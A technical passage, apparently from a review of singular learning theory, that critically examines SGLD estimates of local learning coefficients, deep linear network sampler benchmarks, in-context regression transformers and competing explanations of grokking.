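$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\right] + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

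The step size $\epsilon$ sets both the length of the gradient step and the variance of the noise. Computing the gradient already requires the minibatch loss, so Lau and colleagues average those losses instead of evaluating the loss on the full dataset again.

The estimate $\hat\lambda$ describes the shape of one phase and does not measure its occupancy. Occupancy also depends on the loss, the constant term and all the other phases, so $\hat\lambda$ can be accurate even for a phase with almost no posterior probability.

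With the Gaussian pull, the local free energy grows as some coefficient times $\log n$. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this coefficient equals the learning coefficient of the phase under certain conditions on $\gamma$, which they have not worked out.

### How strong the pull should be

If $\gamma$ is too large, the samples reflect the pull more than the loss. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the exact contribution to the estimate is

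$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma},$$

compared with 1/2 for no pull. A direction therefore loses half of its contribution when $\gamma = n\beta h$. Higher-order minima suffer more, as the two wells $w^2$ and $w^4$ show for $n = 1{,}000$:

| Pull $\gamma$ | Estimate for $w^2$ (true value 0.5) | Estimate for $w^4$ (true value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.483 | 0.190 |
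| 100 | 0.372 | 0.031 |

At $\gamma = 100$ the quartic well appears 12 times as simple as the quadratic one, although the true ratio is 2.

A weak pull avoids this distortion but hardly confines the chain. In the one-parameter example, the wells are 2 apart, so a pull of strength 1 lowers the odds of the other well by a factor of only $e^2$, or about 7. The chain stays in place mainly because of the ridge between the wells.

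In flat directions, where there is no curvature to confine the chain, the run may end before the pull has any effect. The chain takes about $3/(\epsilon\gamma)$ steps to spread to 95% of the variance that the pull allows. For networks of about 100 million parameters, Lau and colleagues used $\epsilon = 2\times10^{-8}$ and $\gamma = 1$, which gives 150 million steps, but they ran only 50,000. Over that run, a flat coordinate drifts by a standard deviation of about 0.03, whereas the pull would have allowed 1. The step size and the number of steps therefore determined how far the chain explored in these directions. For a small language model, they used $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 100$, which gives 30 steps.

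*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) treats the question of what region such chains effectively cover as central to explaining why local sampling works. The estimator's theory assumes a bounded region centred on its point of lowest loss, but a Gaussian pull toward the centre does not set a boundary.

The estimator is also insensitive to structure that changes the loss by much less than $1/(n\beta)$. Suppose a pattern appears in one observation out of 100,000, and a model that misses it has an extra loss of 3 on that observation, or 0.00003 on average. With 100,000 observations, the ordinary posterior penalises that model by 3 nats. The tempered chain, at $n\beta = 8{,}686$, applies a penalty of only 0.26, so it moves almost freely between parameters that capture the pattern and those that don't. The estimate then barely reflects any complexity the pattern requires.

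### Step size and burn-in

Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting. A calculation for a single curved direction shows why. Write $k = n\beta h + \gamma$ for the total curvature that the chain feels. A chain that starts at the centre has, after $t$ small steps, reached a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\epsilon k t}$$

of that direction's final contribution. If the steps are not small, the final contribution is too high by a factor of $1/(1-\epsilon k/4)$, and when $\epsilon k$ reaches 4 the chain diverges.

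So steep directions limit the step size, and flat directions determine how long the run must be. If we accept an overestimate of 10% in the steepest direction and require the flattest to reach 95% of its contribution within 45,000 steps, one step size covers curvatures that differ by a factor of about 5,500. Directions flatter than that contribute too little, which makes the total too low.

Lau and colleagues detect steps that are too large using a formula from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses the same kind of proposal as SGLD but accepts or rejects each one. They compute the acceptance probability on about one step in twenty, without rejecting any, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their written instructions for adjusting the step size are backwards, since they recommend a larger step when acceptance is below this range. Low acceptance indicates numerical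 error, so the step should be smaller.

Burn-in is easier to see. The loss starts at its value at the centre and climbs as the chain spreads out, so early samples make the estimate too low. Lau and colleagues recommend discarding all samples from before the loss levels off, and they warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. This is because, by the formula, a very flat direction adds to the loss almost in proportion to $t$, so with many such directions the loss can be rising gently while still far below its final level.

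In one of their own experiments, they trained a network with 1.9 million parameters to recognise handwritten digits and found learning coefficients of about 1,000, using 60,000 images, $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, $\gamma = 100$ and chains of only 400 steps. Under these settings, a direction needs a curvature of at least 0.12 to reach 95% of its long-run contribution by the last step. The figure of 1,000 could therefore leave out many flatter directions. The experiment mainly compared two training methods under the same sampler settings, and that comparison depends less on the absolute value.

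### Deep linear networks

Checking the estimator requires a large model whose learning coefficient is already known. A deep linear network computes

$$f(x) = W_M\cdots W_2W_1x,$$

a product of matrices with no nonlinear step between them. It can represent only linear functions, but its parameters are highly degenerate, because any invertible matrix inserted between two layers can be cancelled by its inverse. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficient in 2024.

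The formula simplifies when every layer has width $d$ and the product has full rank. The data then determine only the $d^2$ entries of the product, so $\lambda = d^2/2$ for any number of layers. With ten layers of width 100, the network has 100,000 parameters and a learning coefficient of 5,000, a tenth of the value for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

Lau and colleagues generated about a hundred random networks at each of five sizes from 1,000 to 10 million parameters, and 54 at 100 million. They gave each matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, both at the parameters that generated the data and at parameters found by training. The result for trained parameters matters in practice because researchers don't know the true parameter.

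Three features made this test easier than a typical application:

- The labels contained no noise. At the true parameter every minibatch then has zero gradient, so minibatch sampling adds little error nearby.
- The advice on settings came largely from experience with these same networks, and some runs that diverged are missing from the results.
- Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest learning coefficient among all optimal parameters, while the chain started at a random one. Lau and colleagues did not expect the two to differ much but could not be certain.

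An earlier check on minibatches shares the first of these limitations. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using noiseless labels and between 100 and 100,000 observations. SGLD used batches of 32 and MALA used the full dataset. The two samplers' estimates agreed at every size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. Both samplers used the same centre, step size and temperature, so the comparison isolates the effect of minibatches, but it doesn't test whether either estimate was correct.

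### Five samplers compared

Hitchcock and Hoogland turned the deep linear test into a benchmark of five samplers, including SGLD and two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter. RMSPropSGLD keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides the step size by its square root, so steps are shorter in steep directions and longer in flat ones. AdamSGLD does the same and also replaces the gradient with its running average. SGHMC and SGNHT give the parameters momentum, with fixed friction in SGHMC and self-adjusting friction in SGNHT.

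For each size class, they generated 100 problems with a million observations each. They ran each sampler for one chain of 50,000 steps per problem, with batches of 500 and $\gamma = 1$, and discarded the first 90% of the steps. They measured the relative error $(\hat\lambda-\lambda)/\lambda$ over a range of step sizes.

| Size class | Layers | Width | Results for RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
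| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | Somewhat better, but the picture is less clear |
| 1 million | 2–20 | 100–1,000 | Accurate over a wider range of step sizes, with less spread |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | The same, with a clear lead |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | Still the best, by a narrower margin |

All five samplers could reach an average error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, many chains diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. An average near zero can also hide a large spread between networks, so Hitchcock and Hoogland plotted the mean error against the standard deviation. They also counted how often two estimates were in the correct order. The two adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes in the larger models, and they ordered estimates well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

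Of these two, they prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are obvious. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to values far higher than half the parameter count and its loss trace shows large spikes. AdamSGLD's estimates deteriorate gradually while its loss trace looks normal, so a researcher without a known value to compare against could miss the problem.

A 2026 revision of the benchmark clarifies which optimal parameters the formula describes. Hitchcock and Hoogland construct "special" parameters, the most degenerate ones, where Aoyagi's value is exact. They also construct "generic" parameters, which are usually less degenerate, and compute the local value at each using later work on the geometry of these networks. This computation becomes infeasible in large models, so the comparison covers only networks with two to five layers and widths of 5 to 50.

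SGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT were more accurate at generic parameters than at special ones, where SGLD's estimates were too low. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the learning coefficient at generic parameters, but only mildly at special ones. Overall, the two momentum samplers, SGHMC and SGNHT, performed best on these small networks.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. The adaptive step size is one possible cause. When the step size depends on the chain's position, Langevin sampling needs an additional drift term to preserve the intended distribution, and the published pseudocode for both samplers omits it. Repeating the test with that term would show how much of the error comes from omitting it.

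This benchmark does not test one kind of degeneracy. In a deep linear network, the learning coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optimal parameters. The quartic well $w^4$ does not follow this rule. One direction leads away from its minimum, so the rule would give 1/2, but its learning coefficient is 1/4. A strong pull also distorts this kind of minimum the most. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn that this omission limits how far the results carry over to other networks.

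No general guarantee fills the gap. Proofs that SGLD converges usually require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the origin. The loss of a deep linear network with $M$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2M$, so even with two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the distance. A chain that moves too far from the origin can overshoot by more at each step until the numbers overflow.

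### Chains that leave the phase

Although the true learning coefficient is never negative, the estimate is negative whenever the average sampled loss is lower than the loss at the centre. This happens in two ways.

In the first, the centre is not at a minimum. Suppose that in one direction the minimum lies a distance $a$ from the centre and the pull is weak. That direction then contributes

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n\beta h a^2}{2},$$

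which is negative once $a$ exceeds one standard deviation of the tempered posterior in that direction. Networks in the middle of training are often this far from a minimum in some directions.

In the second, the chain starts at a minimum but finds a phase with lower loss. If the new phase has learning coefficient $\lambda_B$ and its loss is lower by $\delta$, the estimate becomes $\lambda_B - n\beta\delta$. The toy autoencoder supplies the numbers for a chain centred on a 5-gon, whose true value is 7:

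| $n$ | Chain stays in the 5-gon | Chain moves to the 5+-gon | Chain moves to the 6-gon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 4,000 | 7.0 | 5.2 | −1.4 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.0 | −13.8 |

A negative estimate makes the failure easy to detect, but the estimate can also be wrong and still look plausible. At $n = 1{,}000$, a chain that has moved entirely to the 5+-gon gives 7.5, which could easily pass for a slightly noisy 7. If the chain instead moves to a phase with higher loss, the estimate rises. For example, a chain centred on the 6-gon that escapes to the 5-gon gives 10.0 at $n = 1{,}000$, where the true value is 8.5.

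Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates for degenerate 4-gons in the autoencoder, probably because a 4-gon leaves two of the six inputs unrepresented. For each of these inputs, the sampling chain can lower the loss by 1/144 by raising an idle output's bias, as in the move from the 5-gon to the 5+-gon. At $n = 1{,}000$, these two changes together reduce the estimate by 2, and moving on to a 5-gon reduces it further.

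When estimates are negative, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull (a larger $\gamma$). Smaller steps and shorter chains limit how much of the phase the chain explores, and a stronger pull makes the estimate reflect the shape of the pull instead of the loss. For difficult cases, they recommend keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and lowering the step size while lengthening the chain.

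It helps to plot each chain's loss alongside the loss at the centre. If the trace is level and then drops, the samples before the drop may still describe the original phase, and the drop reveals a better phase nearby. Deleting negative estimates discards this information. In experiments on the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues manually removed negative and divergent estimates. They report that these were rare and did not change the curves, but in general removing negative estimates pushes an average upwards, since it removes the chains that found lower loss and keeps those that left for higher loss.

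### Calibration without a known answer

For an image classifier or a language model, there is no theoretical value to check the estimate against. Researchers instead run a calibration sweep, in which they repeat the estimate over a grid of settings and look for a range where it hardly changes.

Hitchcock and Hoogland swept the step size from 0.0001 to 0.003 while estimating the learning coefficient of a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) in a four-layer transformer at many points during training. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned invalid numbers, while SGLD could return plausible ones.

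A stable range is necessary but does not prove that the value is right. Under the burn-in formula, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps leaves $\epsilon t$ unchanged, so the flat directions are missing to the same extent in both runs. A sweep should therefore vary the total $\epsilon t$ as well as the step size. It should also vary $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ separately, because a direction's contribution depends on their ratio.

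Lau and colleagues trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters ten times. Their estimates of the learning coefficient were very similar across runs, and all were a small fraction of the parameter count. The agreement shows that training reached similar solutions and that the sampler behaved similarly at each one, but all ten estimates could share the same bias.

For ResNet18, they relied on comparisons between estimates. They calibrated the sampler once for each set of experiments, then kept its settings fixed while they varied how the network was trained. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and greater momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The estimates can be in the right order even if they are all too low, provided the error is similar for every network. A change in training could violate this condition if it also changes the curvature of the solution, because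 the same step size would then suit some networks better than others.

### Transformers that memorise tasks

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct use of local estimates to explain a phase change in transformers. Each training sequence contains 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a vector of eight random numbers and $y$ is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights, which Carroll and colleagues call the task, stay the same within a sequence. The transformer must predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it.

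The tasks come from a fixed list of $M$, and there are two good ways to predict. Ridge regression estimates the weights from the earlier pairs and works for any task. The other method memorises the list and averages its tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs. Memorising is optimal for every finite $M$, but its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as the list grows.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply of tasks. They tested each transformer on new tasks, where memorising does badly, to see which method it was using.

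| Number of tasks | Behaviour during training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Moves directly to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then turns to memorising |
| 182 and 256 | Ends between the two |
| 362 or more | Moves to ridge regression and stays there |

They explain the middle range by the trade-off between loss and complexity. In their account, memorising should have the lower loss but the higher learning coefficient, so it dominates only later. With very few tasks, memorising should have both the lower loss and the lower learning coefficient, and so dominate from the start.

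Two measurements support this explanation. The difference in loss between the two ideal methods shrinks as $M$ grows, and the estimated learning coefficient of the memorising transformers rises with $M$, passing that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour begins. The second is stronger evidence because the estimates could have come out in the opposite order.

The test has gaps, however. Carroll and colleagues could estimate the learning coefficient only for transformers at the end of training. They took the value for ridge regression from transformers trained on large numbers of tasks and used it for every number of tasks $M$, although the learning coefficient depends on the data distribution, which changes with $M$. Some transformers approached ridge regression during training and then moved away, and there is no estimate for these at the point where they were closest to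 it. The estimates for transformers that memorise the tasks also level off above 32 tasks, although more tasks should be harder to memorise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these transformers memorise the tasks only approximately.

The explanation also predicts that the transformers should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorising for any finite number of tasks $M$, yet with 362 or more tasks they never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, without choosing among them: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change, and a genuine difference between training and Bayesian inference.

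### Training steps are not sample size

The transformer results show behaviour over training steps, while the free energy formula describes the posterior at a given sample size. The learning coefficient can rise through a series of plateaus as either training steps or sample size increases, but the causes are different.

In a curve over training steps, the dataset stays fixed and the centre of each estimate is the point the optimiser has reached. A jump in the curve means that training has moved to a region with a different shape. In a curve over sample size, the posterior changes, and a jump means that most of its probability has moved.

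In the toy autoencoder with 1,000 observations, training took some networks from a 5-gon to a 5+-gon, while the posterior already favoured the 6-gon. Accurate local estimates of the learning coefficient would rise from 7 to 8.5 during such a run. The 6-gon's learning coefficient is also 8.5, so the final estimate would match the posterior's value even though the network had reached a different polygon.

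A curve over training steps is still useful for finding candidate phases. A researcher can take one parameter from each plateau and compare their losses and learning coefficients at a common sample size. This avoids treating the number of training steps as if it were the number of observations.

### Predicting a critical sample size

With two candidate phases, the two losses and two local estimates supply $\Delta L$ and $\Delta\lambda$ in the equation for the critical sample size. Carroll and colleagues leave out the constant term $\Delta c$ and use the equation only to predict the order of events. Predicting an actual sample size requires much greater accuracy. If the inputs contain small errors, the solution shifts by approximately

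$$\frac{n\,\delta(\Delta L) + \log n\;\delta(\Delta\lambda) + \delta(\Delta c)}{|\Delta L| - \Delta\lambda/n},$$

where $\delta$ marks the error in each input. The denominator is the rate at which the log-odds change with each additional observation. Solving the equation again for the 5-gon and 6-gon, with the prior constants that Chen and colleagues used, gives these results:

| Change in the inputs | Predicted critical size |
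|---|---|
| None | 601 |
| $\Delta\lambda$ higher by 0.5 | 782 |
| $\Delta\lambda$ lower by 0.5 | 429 |
| $\Delta L$ closer to zero by 0.001 | 636 |
| $\Delta c$ higher by 1 | 656 |

An error of 0.5 in $\Delta\lambda$ thus moves the prediction by about 180 observations. Estimating $\Delta\lambda$ that accurately is hard because it is only 1.5, the difference between 8.5 and 7. If each estimate has an independent error of 10%, the difference has a standard error of 1.1, and the predicted transition ranges from about 240 to 1,010 observations within one standard error either way.

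Errors shared by both estimates affect the prediction less. If the sampler overestimates both coefficients by 10%, $\Delta\lambda$ rises only to 1.65 and the prediction to 655. This is a good reason to use the same sampler and settings for both phases. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that a sampler's bias depends on how degenerate the parameter is, and degeneracy distinguishes the two phases. Some of the bias will therefore remain in the difference.

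In a large network, the location of a transition can be easier to predict than the occupancies near it. Suppose two phases have learning coefficients of 1,000 and 1,100, the constant term is negligible, and the true critical sample size is 60,000. Independent errors of 1% in the two estimates give $\Delta\lambda$ a standard error of about 15. An error of that size moves the predicted critical size by 16%, or nearly 10,000 observations, which is still accurate enough for many purposes. But it also changes the log-odds between the phases at 60,000 observations by 164 nats, and the true occupancy goes from 10% to 90% within only about 260 observations. At almost every sample size within the margin of error, one phase therefore holds practically all of the posterior, but we cannot tell which from the local estimates.

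## Networks that grok: equilibrium transitions and delayed escape

Local free energies determine which phase a posterior favours, but not how long a network takes to reach it. Both questions arise in grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first reported it in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

Grokking has two candidate explanations. In the first, most of the posterior mass moves from a phase that generalises badly to one that generalises well. In the second, most of the mass is already in the phase that generalises well, but the network is in a metastable phase and takes a long time to leave.

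The two explanations are compatible. The posterior depends on the data and not on training time, so a delay on a fixed dataset always reflects the time the network takes to move between phases. A change of preferred phase can explain why a network groks at one dataset size but not at another.

### An equilibrium theory for two tasks

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, develop the first explanation. In their first task, a fixed "teacher" direction $w^*$ of length 1 generates the targets. With $z = w^*\cdot x$, the target is

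$$y = z + \epsilon\,(z^3 - 3z),$$

a linear part plus a smaller cubic part. The network that learns it has $N$ hidden units with an S-shaped activation. The second task is addition modulo a prime $P$, with a network that squares the input to each hidden unit.

The networks train by Langevin dynamics with weight decay, so long runs sample the posterior for a Gaussian prior and observation noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

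For the first task, they reduce the posterior to one number per hidden unit, the overlap $q = w\cdot w^*$ between the unit's incoming weights and the teacher. In the limit of large networks, each unit draws $q$ independently from a density proportional to $e^{-d\,S(q)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and

$$S(q) = \frac{q^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{q^2}{r}\left(b - \frac{2c\,q^2}{r}\right)^2, \qquad r = 1 + 2\sigma_w^2 + 2q^2.$$

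The first term comes from the prior and pulls $q$ towards zero. The second rewards alignment with the teacher for as long as the network still makes errors, and $b$ and $c$ are its remaining errors in the linear and cubic parts. The control parameter is

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN},$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ set the prior variances of the incoming and outgoing weights. More data, less noise or a narrower network all raise $u$.

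| Phase | Predicted distribution of $q$ |
|---|---|
| Low $u$ | One Gaussian peak at zero |
| Mixed | A peak at zero and two near $\pm1$ |
| High $u$ | Only the peaks away from zero |

The mixed phase covers a range of $u$ because the units affect one another. Each unit that aligns reduces the remaining error, which lowers the benefit of aligning another. Rubin and colleagues compare the aligned units to water droplets forming in vapour. A phase in their sense describes how hidden units are distributed, and a single network can contain both aligned and unaligned units.

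### How well the samples match

In theory, the mixed phase starts at $u \approx 30.2$ for $\epsilon = -0.3$. With 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 observations, that corresponds to $\sigma^2 = 0.18$. Rubin and colleagues varied the noise instead of the sample size, which is equivalent in their theory because $n$ appears only in the ratio $n/\sigma^2$.

The experiment used 200 networks trained on 50 random datasets for 360,000 epochs (passes through the data) and was repeated at several network sizes. Before the transition, the measured distribution of $q$ followed the prediction, and the match extended to rarer values of $q$ in larger networks. After the transition, the additional peaks appeared. The networks began to learn the cubic part around $\sigma^2 = 0.18$, and the change was sharper in larger networks.

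However, the experiment used only five noise levels. The two closest to the transition, 0.15 and 0.20, correspond to $u = 43.5$ and $u = 24.5$, so the agreement with 30.2 is only as precise as that interval. At a fixed noise of 0.18, the same interval would run from 2,700 to 3,600 observations.

The modular addition results come from solving the equations numerically, without sampling any networks. For $P = 401$, the mixed phase begins at $\sigma^2 \approx 0.227$ and ends near 0.175, and the error falls by 30% in between. The training data include every possible sum, so there are no held-out examples on which a network could generalise late. The calculation also adds a sixth-power weight penalty, chosen to make the equations tractable.

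### Did the networks reach equilibrium?

As evidence of equilibrium, Rubin and colleagues say only that they used low learning rates and trained for long enough. They do not report runs of different lengths or runs started from aligned weights. The match before the transition does not show equilibrium either, because randomly initialised units already have overlaps near zero, so a frozen chain would match too.

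The peaks beyond the transition are better evidence, since units must have moved there from random starts. The formula for $S(q)$ also suggests that units could move easily. If the wells are equally deep at $u = 30.2$ and the network has not yet learned the cubic part, the ridge between them is only about 1.5 nats high for one unit with 150 inputs. Freezing is therefore unlikely to explain this transition. The ridge's height is proportional to $d$, so a run of the same length might be too short with 1,500 inputs.

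Counting aligned units in each network separately would be a further check. If 10% of 700 independent units align, most networks should have between about 55 and 85 aligned units. If half the networks had 140 and the others had none, that would suggest that whole networks had frozen in different states. A histogram pooled over all networks would look the same in both cases.

The theory does not describe a gap between training and test error, because it replaces sums over the data with integrals. To look for one, Rubin and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of several widths on only 600 observations, with a stronger cubic part, for seven million epochs. Reducing the width from 2,800 to 700 produced the aligned peaks, and at 700 the test loss fell sharply after a long plateau. Both explanations seem to apply here: the width determines whether the aligned phase has appreciable probability,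 and the plateau is the time the network takes to reach that phase.

### Deliberately trapping a network

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) develops the second explanation. Ersoy and Wiesner study a three-layer linear network that can learn two features, which are input-output correlations of strength 0.9 and 0.8. They add L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights that acts like a Gaussian prior.

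Suppose the network has learned an amount $a$ of a feature of strength $s$. When the three layers contribute equally, that feature adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-s)^2 + \tfrac{3\rho}{2}\,a^{2/3}$$

to the regularised loss, up to a constant, where $\rho$ is the regularisation strength. Near $a = 0$, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so ignoring the feature is always a local minimum. A second minimum, where the network has learned most of the feature, exists only while $\rho$ is below $3(s/4)^{4/3}$. The two minima have equal loss at the lower value $\rho = (s/2)^{4/3}$.

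| Feature strength | Equal loss at $\rho$ | Learned minimum disappears at $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.351 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.411 |

This gives coexisting phases with zero, one or two learned features, which Ersoy and Wiesner call rank 0, rank 1 and rank 2. To trap a network, they trained it at a $\rho$ high enough to remove one or both features, then lowered $\rho$ and continued training. They used 512 observations, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.08, and repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

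| Starting point | Time to learn both features |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Rank-1 phase | About 5,500 epochs |
| Rank-0 phase | More than 10,000 epochs, with over 7,000 to learn the first feature |

The starting point alone changed the training time by a factor of several hundred. But networks that grok usually start from random weights, and here starting from random weights led to no delay. To explain ordinary grokking this way, one also has to show why training would enter the trap.

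A second difficulty is that the text gives $\rho$ as 0.32 for this experiment, while a figure caption gives 0.03. At 0.32, the equations above imply that the rank-1 phase is better than the rank-2 phase by 0.020 in loss, so the networks would have left the preferred phase for a metastable one. At 0.03, the rank-2 phase is clearly better, but the barrier is only about 0.00002.

### The predicted escape time

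Minibatch noise acts roughly like a temperature proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ divided by the batch size $B$. By Kramers' law, the average escape time $\tau$ should then satisfy

$$\log\tau = \text{constant} + K\,\frac{B}{\eta},$$

where $K$ is proportional to the barrier height. Ersoy and Wiesner tested this with five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005 and found a nearly straight line, with $R^2 = 0.991$. They did not vary the batch size.

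The fit is weaker evidence for a barrier than it seems. They measured time in epochs, and a network with a tenth of the learning rate needs about ten times as many epochs to travel the same distance, whether or not there is a barrier. If escape time were proportional to $1/\eta$, a straight line fitted at these five learning rates would still have an $R^2$ of 0.91.

The slope implies a barrier of 0.15, but they calculate 0.003 for the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the network's 170 dimensions. In Kramers' formula, however, the curvature in those dimensions multiplies the escape time by a factor that does not depend on the noise, so it doesn't affect the slope. Solving their equations at $\rho = 0.32$ gives a barrier of 0.028, so most of the discrepancy may be an arithmetic error. The rest could come from converting gradient noise to a temperature, because they estimated the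 total noise in all directions instead of the noise along the escape path.

In a last experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced the usual grokking curve, with test error well above training error until both fell. They trained on 25 observations with $\rho = 0.0025$, starting in the rank-1 phase, and the network escaped after about 1,500 epochs. The stated batch size was 64, which is larger than the dataset, so unless they sampled with replacement, each batch contained all the data and there was no minibatch noise to drive an escape.

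Slow weight growth could produce the same delay. If each layer's weight for the second feature began at 0.01, ordinary gradient descent at the experiment's learning rate of 0.1 would take roughly 1,500 steps to learn that feature. The experiment therefore shows that learning one feature late can look like grokking, but it doesn't show that noise ended the delay.

### Sweeping in both directions

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on the direction from which it reached its current settings. To test for it, a researcher changes the control parameter in small steps, starting each run from the end of the previous one, and then reverses the sweep. Equilibrium runs jump at the same parameter value in both directions, while frozen runs jump at different values.

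The weaker feature in Ersoy and Wiesner's network shows how this works:

| $\rho$ | Barrier to learning the feature | Barrier to losing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| 0.295 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.351 | 0.040 | 0 |

If each run is long enough to cross a barrier of 0.013, the network learns the feature near $\rho = 0.25$ as $\rho$ falls and loses it near $\rho = 0.31$ as $\rho$ rises. If runs are long enough to cross a barrier of 0.020, these transitions occur at about 0.287 and 0.298. The loop narrows around the point of equal loss, although the volumes of the two phases can shift the true transition away from that point.

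Ersoy and Wiesner made only one sweep of $\rho$, which they describe as rising in one passage and falling in another. They observed jumps at 0.36 and 0.42, close to where the learned minima disappear. This suggests that $\rho$ was rising, because a falling sweep should jump mainly below the equal-loss values. Their single sweep therefore located the limit of metastability rather than the transition.

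The midpoint of a loop is an unreliable substitute. In the zero-noise limit, the rising sweep jumps at 0.351 and the falling sweep never jumps, because ignoring the feature remains a local minimum for every positive $\rho$.

### Changing the run length or the noise

If a jump moves when the runs are longer, it is at least partly due to delayed escape, as in the one-parameter example. The effect of changing the noise is harder to interpret. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, $\sigma^2$ is part of the posterior, so lowering it changes both which phase has more probability and how quickly the chain moves. A clean test for delayed escape holds $\sigma^2$ fixed and changes the run length. In ordinary training, a higher learning rate speeds up escape but may also change the long-run distribution.

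A delay can occur without an energy barrier. *How to explain grokking* (2024) proposes that the network wanders among solutions with zero training error until it leaves narrow ravines for a wide valley. With fewer observations, the region where it starts is larger, so leaving it takes exponentially longer.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) gives a related account in which grokking resembles the slow relaxation of a glass. The generalising solutions are accessible and more numerous, but the network moves toward them slowly because gradients are weak once the training loss has fallen.

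The spread of escape times can help distinguish these mechanisms. Escape times over a single barrier are roughly exponentially distributed, so their standard deviation is about equal to their mean. If the network instead drifts steadily along a slope, runs that start at the same place should escape at similar times. Ersoy and Wiesner's 50 seeds would be enough for a first comparison, but their scaling test uses only the average escape time.

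### Informed starts in wide Bayesian networks

A more direct test compares two runs, an uninformed one that starts from random weights and an informed one that starts from the suspected solution. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to networks whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, with about as many observations as weights. Its main one-layer experiments use 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, which gives 20,000 weights into the hidden layer.

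Another network of the same design, the teacher, generates the data. With little data, the posterior is in a "universal" phase, where the weights have no overlap with the teacher's and the network learns at most a quadratic approximation of the target. With more data, it enters a "specialised" phase, where hidden units align with the teacher's. The theory gives the test error in both phases and shows which phase has the lower free energy.

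Hamiltonian Monte Carlo started at the teacher's weights follows the specialised phase closely, even where the theory predicts that this phase is only metastable. Relying on this informed start alone would therefore underestimate the sample size at which the transition occurs. Relying on an uninformed start can overestimate it. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), simulations of a ReLU network reached the specialised phase only from an informed start.

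Whether random starts succeed seems to depend on the output weights. Barbier and colleagues found the specialised phase hard to reach when these weights take only a few discrete values, but not when they vary continuously.

For networks with odd activation functions, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reports a test error that stays constant as data increase and then drops suddenly. The curve looks like grokking, but it plots error against the amount of data rather than training time. The simulations used informed starts, so they support the predicted error of the specialised phase but don't show that training from random weights would reach that phase.

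In equilibrium, once the unavoidable noise is removed, a network drawn at random from the posterior has twice the test error of the averaged predictions. Barbier and colleagues found that this relation also holds on metastable plateaus, so checking it can show that a chain is still settling but not that it has settled in the wrong phase.

If the two starts lead to different phases, only comparing the phases' free energies can determine which is preferred. A real task has no teacher to start from, but a network that has already grokked, or one trained on more data, can serve as the informed start. If it quickly loses its test accuracy when sampling begins on the smaller dataset, the generalising phase is probably not even metastable there.

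### Training runs as posterior samples

Most grokking experiments use ordinary training and not a posterior sampler. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, ask what distribution stochastic gradient descent (SGD) approaches after a long time. They model it as diffusion through a porous material, where narrow passages slow the movement. Within a region where the diffusion coefficient $D$ is roughly constant, and with the friction constant set to 1, the long-run distribution is

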